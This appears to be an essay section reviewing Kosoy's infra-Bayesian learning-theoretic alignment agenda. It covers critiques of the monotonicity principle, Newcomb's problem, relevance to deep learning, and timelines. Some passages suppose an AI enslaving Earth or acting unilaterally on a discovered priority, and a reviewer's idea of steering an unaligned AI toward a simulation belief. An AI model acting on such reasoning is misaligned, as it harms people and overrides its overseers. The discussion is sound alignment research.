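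The review then goes through AIXI's defects and asks how far infra-Bayesianism had dealt with each.

| Problem | The reviewer's verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|
| A prior that is uncomputable and slow to learn from | Not addressed yet |
| Traps | Not addressed, and the most serious defect of all |
| Nonrealizability | A real improvement of uncertain size |
| Games between similar agents | Only the most preliminary results |
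| Newcomb's problem and its relatives | Handled well |

The most damaging criticism concerns traps. Kosoy would not have disputed it, because she regarded traps as a separate problem from the start.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism got a more mixed reception. It addresses how an agent should apply Occam's razor when it has to locate itself in the universe, how it should reason about being in a simulation, and how its values can survive a change in its picture of the world. The reviewer found these questions more interesting than the others and more likely to matter for alignment, and took it as a good sign that a framework built for the first question also offered an answer to the last.

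Several details raised doubts. Under physicalism, a true theory of the universe is supposed to be short, but a physicalist hypothesis must also cover the outputs of programs and the way physics depends on them. Kosoy answered that any agent needs beliefs about computations it has not run, so AIXI is no better off. Calculations were also difficult. Even five yes-or-no programs have 32 possible combinations of outputs and more than four billion sets of such combinations, and the theory works with convex sets of probability distributions over objects of this kind. Finally, the agent values only which computations the universe runs, so it would not object to simulating the moments of a person's life a thousand years apart or, to some extent, out of order. The reviewer was uneasy about this and thought most people would be more so.

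The decisive objection was to the monotonicity principle, under which no event can be worse than nothing happening. An agent that follows this principle would create a hell in return for an ice cream. Kosoy's best reply at the time was that the reachable universe is probably finite, so a hell takes up room that a heaven could have filled. The reviewer answered that this would not stop an agent from enslaving the Earth to launch its space probes slightly sooner, if a delay would put distant galaxies out of reach. The agent might also run short of ordinary pleasures to simulate and turn to the joy of rescuing someone else from a torture chamber, since the torture itself would not count against it. The reviewer called physicalism "a failed framework" on these grounds. The reviewer saw no way to remove the principle without replacing the whole machinery, and later added that even ordinary infra-Bayesianism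 leads to it under one fairly natural assumption.

A commenter agreed that the flaw was fatal and traced it to Kosoy's attempt to make one theory cover both what an agent can do and what it should value. The commenter thought the model might work if it covered only capability, but also thought that no choice of prior could defend against simulators if an AI has good evidence that a superintelligence is simulating it and chooses to cooperate.

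The reviewer advised newcomers to pick a problem and try to solve it alone before reading Kosoy's solution. The reviewer thought they would probably fail but would then understand the reasons for her choices, and that there was a fair chance someone would find a framework in which results came more easily. The reviewer considered the evidence for infra-Bayesianism so thin that choosing it meant trusting Kosoy's hunch over one's own. According to the review, Kosoy agreed that there was no strong evidence yet and would have been glad to see something better.

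The reviewer also hoped that someone would return to these questions in a year or two, and some of the answers have since improved. The bandit and episodic bounds of 2024 and 2025 are theorems of the kind the reviewer had found lacking, and Ogren's paper removes the monotonicity principle while keeping most of the machinery, which the reviewer had not thought possible. Neither development addresses traps, and the repaired physicalism still has no theory of learning. The reviewer's complaint about missing guarantees was fair in February 2023 but is too strong now. Traps are still the worst problem, as the reviewer judged them to be.

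### Does the Nirvana trick put in the answer?

The liveliest exchange under the review was about whether infra-Bayesianism solves Newcomb's problem, the one point on which the review had praised the theory without reservation. A commenter denied that it does, arguing that the Nirvana trick makes the agent ignore the cases in which Omega predicts wrongly, and that one could simply exclude those cases by hand. The commenter thought the trick only made it look as if the decision came from the theory, when the designers had put it in themselves.

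Kosoy replied that a more general version of the theory doesn't need the infinite reward. But she thought the commenter had missed the main point, which is what an agent can learn. Philosophers usually test decision theories on agents that already know how the world works. A classical reinforcement learner that plays the original problem repeatedly learns to take one box, but in other repeated games of this sort it fails to approach the best attainable reward. An infra-Bayesian agent provably succeeds, as long as nothing in the game depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs.

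This answers the charge of circularity, because the agent no longer starts with the right hypothesis. But Kosoy acknowledged that she had a standard for agents to meet and no algorithm that meets it efficiently in this setting. An inefficient algorithm is easy to find, since the agent can treat each complete policy as an arm of a slot machine and try them out. With two possible actions in each of thirty situations, there are more than a billion policies. Kosoy dismissed this approach as blind trial and error that makes no use of regularities in the world.

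The commenter also raised the case of the perfect predictor with transparent boxes, where the theory leads to the wrong choice unless there is some noise. Kosoy leaned towards accepting this. She argued that an agent has to drop a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out, or it cannot learn, so it should not be expected to keep following a plan made for impossible situations. "There is being updateless, and then there is being too updateless," she wrote. The commenter expected more of a learning agent. Kosoy answered that an impossibility theorem probably rules this out, though she did not prove one there.

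She corrected her account after Ogren pointed out that it did not fit physicalism. A physicalist agent would take one box in a repeated version of the transparent problem, and it departs from full updatelessness only in stranger cases. In one such case, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's game, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. A fully updateless agent takes one box, but the physicalist agent might take both, because it regards the version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable.

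The exchange did not change the commenter's mind. The commenter concluded that the disagreement was about basic philosophy and decided not to study the theory in depth, but did take away one idea, that decision theories should be judged on agents that still have to learn.

### Napoleon, chess and deep learning

Other objections concern whether the theorems are useful, even if they are correct. The review uses chess to explain the argument for Kosoy's approach. Nobody can explain in detail what happens inside Garry Kasparov's brain or the neural network of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. But both roughly approximate minimax, a procedure that searches the whole tree of possible games. We can prove that minimax never falls for the scholar's mate, a four-move trap for beginners, and reasonably expect that Kasparov and AlphaZero won't either. A theory of ideal agents might support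 predictions about real AI systems in the same way.

The reviewer countered with the example of Napoleon. The first AI systems able to defeat humanity, the reviewer argued, might be about as capable as Napoleon and the bomb designer Edward Teller combined, and also able to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when the evidence changed, so he was an approximate optimizer of some sort. He may even have been closer to an infra-Bayesian optimizer than to a Bayesian one, since people prepare for the worst. But knowing this would not have helped a British general predict his movements or a schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful. The reviewer expected the first transformative AI to be a similar collection of heuristics, but more alien.

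In chess the goal and the rules are fixed, so a stronger player has to come closer to minimax in the positions that matter. Nobody knows whether or how soon more capable AI systems come closer to any ideal agent in the same way. According to someone who asked her, Kosoy guessed that viewing real systems as approximate infra-Bayesian agents would yield useful insights. The person who asked thought it more likely that the first dangerous systems would not be very coherent.

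A related dispute about Bayesian models in general raised the same point. A critic compared studying ideally rational agents to studying infinitely large animals, which nobody would expect to show what real animals have in common. A defender replied that ideas such as social dilemmas and costly signals are indispensable and can't be stated precisely without a formal model of preferences and beliefs, so critics should argue about particular applications. The learning-theoretic agenda still has few applications to trained networks that could be judged this way.

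One of Kosoy's answers to the gap between her agents and deep learning is to understand deep learning better. She has written that theorists will more likely than not have a pretty good theory of it within a decade. She has also suggested that deep learning works because something like her frugal prior exists, which would connect it to her own theory. The reviewer favoured more theory of deep learning but doubted that it would connect with the agenda, because even a successful mathematical account of the human brain would probably look nothing like a description of an ideal agent.

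Her other answer is that people should not build powerful AI by methods they do not understand. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, she distinguishes an alignment strategy, a way of solving the technical problem, from a "metastrategy", a way of reaching such a solution in time. Learning human values is one strategy, and delegating alignment research to AI is another. Her "conservative metastrategy" begins by stopping, as far as possible, all work on AI capability outside the process meant to make AI safe. This fits what she told Petillo in 2023, that without a theory nobody can foresee when a trend in existing systems will break. In this approach, the theory is supposed to determine which systems people build.

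A commenter on that essay objected that the methods Kosoy prefers may be no safer, because replacing a neural network with logic or explicit probabilities does not make a system easier to interpret or prove safe. The commenter suspected "mathophilia", or perhaps envy of physics, in parts of the alignment field. The commenter thought machine learning, AI design and psychology, which use mathematics but seldom rely on rigorous proof, had more to offer. Nor did the commenter find it obvious that a competent civilization would choose the conservative path.

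In a 2025 discussion, another critic who wanted a more rigorous theory of agency argued that infra-Bayesianism would probably survive in practice as a way to make language models more cautious in unfamiliar situations. To compete with language models, an implementation would have to adjust how companies train them to act, or the software around them. The critic expected few of the theorems to carry over, and results that assume a world without traps seemed to the critic to have little to do with a safe language-model agent. The critic noted that Michael Cohen's research on cautious agents already works much like this at times, apparently drawing on infra-Bayesianism for intuition rather than technical results.

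Kosoy replied that she did not usually consider a safer language-model agent a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess remained PSI, and she thought no one could be confident about any approach until the theory of agents was developed. She declined to discuss heuristic implementations in public because she thought the information might be dangerous. The critic accepted her reason but pointed out that the conversation could go no further. This hurts the agenda's credibility, because outsiders must judge its practical promise without seeing the ideas most relevant to it.

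Another participant thought the critic lacked imagination and suggested that there might be neural architectures, close to today's, that learn an explicit model of the world and plan with it, instead of having reward shape whole chains of reasoning. In this participant's view, such systems could be more transparent, and the theory might be more useful for them. The critic agreed this was possible in principle but thought it would be very hard for such systems to catch up with language models.

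The objection from deep learning is strong against the agenda's positive guarantees, because a regret bound for an algorithm that tracks an ellipsoid of hypotheses implies nothing about a network trained on text. The objection is much weaker against the negative results. If an agent must choose between two buttons and the first press is final, no agent can do better than even odds in the worst case. The lower bounds in Kosoy's thesis also hold for every algorithm. These theorems already apply to neural networks wherever their assumptions about the environment hold. They help designers by showing which guarantees are impossible, but Kosoy wants more than that from the theory.

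### Whether strange discoveries would break it

The reviewer's last objection was to PSI's aim of an AI that works out people's values and maximizes them. The reviewer gave the example of Boltzmann brains, hypothetical minds that might form by chance from random fluctuations long after the stars have gone out. If an AI decided that these mattered morally, the reviewer wanted it to report the argument and let people think it over rather than sacrifice the Earth to a new priority. The reviewer also thought an AI with short-term, local goals was less likely to go wrong over an unforeseen cosmological puzzle.

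In their conversations Kosoy had sometimes answered such worries with physics, arguing, for instance, that quantum mechanics does not seem to allow Boltzmann brains, but she did not propose relying on these arguments for safety. She told the reviewer that they might be entirely wrong, and that working out the mathematics was usually a better way to understand such questions than "lots of philosophical hand-waving". The reviewer understood her plan to be a guarantee that covers every scenario, so that nobody has to list the strange ones, but doubted that anyone could prove one.

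Kosoy has said that before trusting an AI she would want a lot of detailed mathematical theory, with modelling assumptions that researchers had checked against computational experiments and sciences such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. The two therefore agree that nobody should switch on such a system with present knowledge, but disagree about whether research could ever provide enough knowledge.

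Kosoy designed physicalism partly so that an AI would not act on the belief that it is in a simulation. The reviewer agreed that an aligned AI should not act on this belief, but speculated that an unaligned AI that held it might spare humanity for fear of angering the simulators. If the situation were desperate enough, the reviewer would steer an AI towards the belief, and called this a Hail Mary.

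### Is there enough time?

Kosoy ended *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* in 2023 with "See you all in 2028", which suggests another report after five years, the same interval that had passed since the first outline. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, the event Kosoy is preparing for could begin before her next report.

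Kosoy's own timeline was much longer. In the 2025 discussion she thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained, which would mean after 2040. She also wrote that no method was likely to make a dent in the probability of catastrophe within two years. The critic doubted that anyone could complete a theory of agents soon, or at all. She answered that she meant "complete" in the way information theory is, because engineers can use it to design communication systems. Complexity theory would also qualify, since it describes its subject rigorously even though many of its main conjectures remain unproved. This goal is more attainable than the word "complete" suggests, but in the plan, toy models, semi-realistic models and engineering still come after it.

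If the forecasts of short timelines are right, the agenda will not be finished in time unless something slows AI development or speeds up the research. Kosoy has long argued that delay is useful only if someone uses the time to develop a theory. Her conservative metastrategy depends on a pause, and she supports campaigns for one.

Kosoy had also considered a scenario in which more time would become available without anyone acting to create it. In this "imitation plateau", AI reaches roughly human level by imitating people and then stalls. With enough computing power, a human mind could be simple enough for a learning algorithm to include among its hypotheses, while the world as a whole remained far too complex. By imitating people, the algorithm could then gain their ability to cope with this problem, known as nonrealizability, which it could not handle by itself. Much of the economy would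 be automated, but progress to superhuman AI would wait until somebody worked out what was missing, perhaps with help from AI researchers. A commenter replied that large organizations of such imitators might soon exceed the human level. Kosoy thought this could fail, because a whole organization may be too complex for the next system to imitate.

The plateau had not appeared by late 2026. By then, AI systems were solving open problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve, which is more than one would expect from plain imitation. Her scenario did allow for some superhuman performance, because an imitated person can think faster and always be at their best.

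### Machines that prove theorems

The same development could help the agenda. Its stated bottleneck is a shortage of people who can prove things, and AI can now do much of that work. The change has already reached learning theory, the field from which the agenda takes its methods. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026), who research the theory of machine learning, report that AI tools can develop and write rigorous proofs when prompted with only a high-level sketch.

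This describes much of the work that the agenda has struggled to fund. Appel's work on the 2020 proofs was of this kind, as were most of the trainees' projects. Soares's doubt about whether alignment researchers' efforts add up applies less here, since an AI that completes Kosoy's proofs has no competing vision.

The agenda was short of concepts as well as proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis recalls a theorem that he knew to be true as soon as he thought of it. It was easy to state, and proving it would have been straightforward, though the proof needed hundreds of pages of detail that he never wrote. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to express. Bessis adds that research is not always like this, but work on the agenda often has been. The step from sets of distributions to infradistributions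 and the bridge transform's account of what it means to run a program were both mainly new definitions.

If half of the remaining work is finding definitions, instant proofs would at most double the agenda's speed. AI may eventually find good definitions too. A computer can check a proof even if nobody trusts the system that wrote it, but no such check exists for whether a formula captures what people mean by "values" or a "user". Kosoy would have to judge the proposed definitions herself or rely on an AI whose alignment the theory was supposed to establish.
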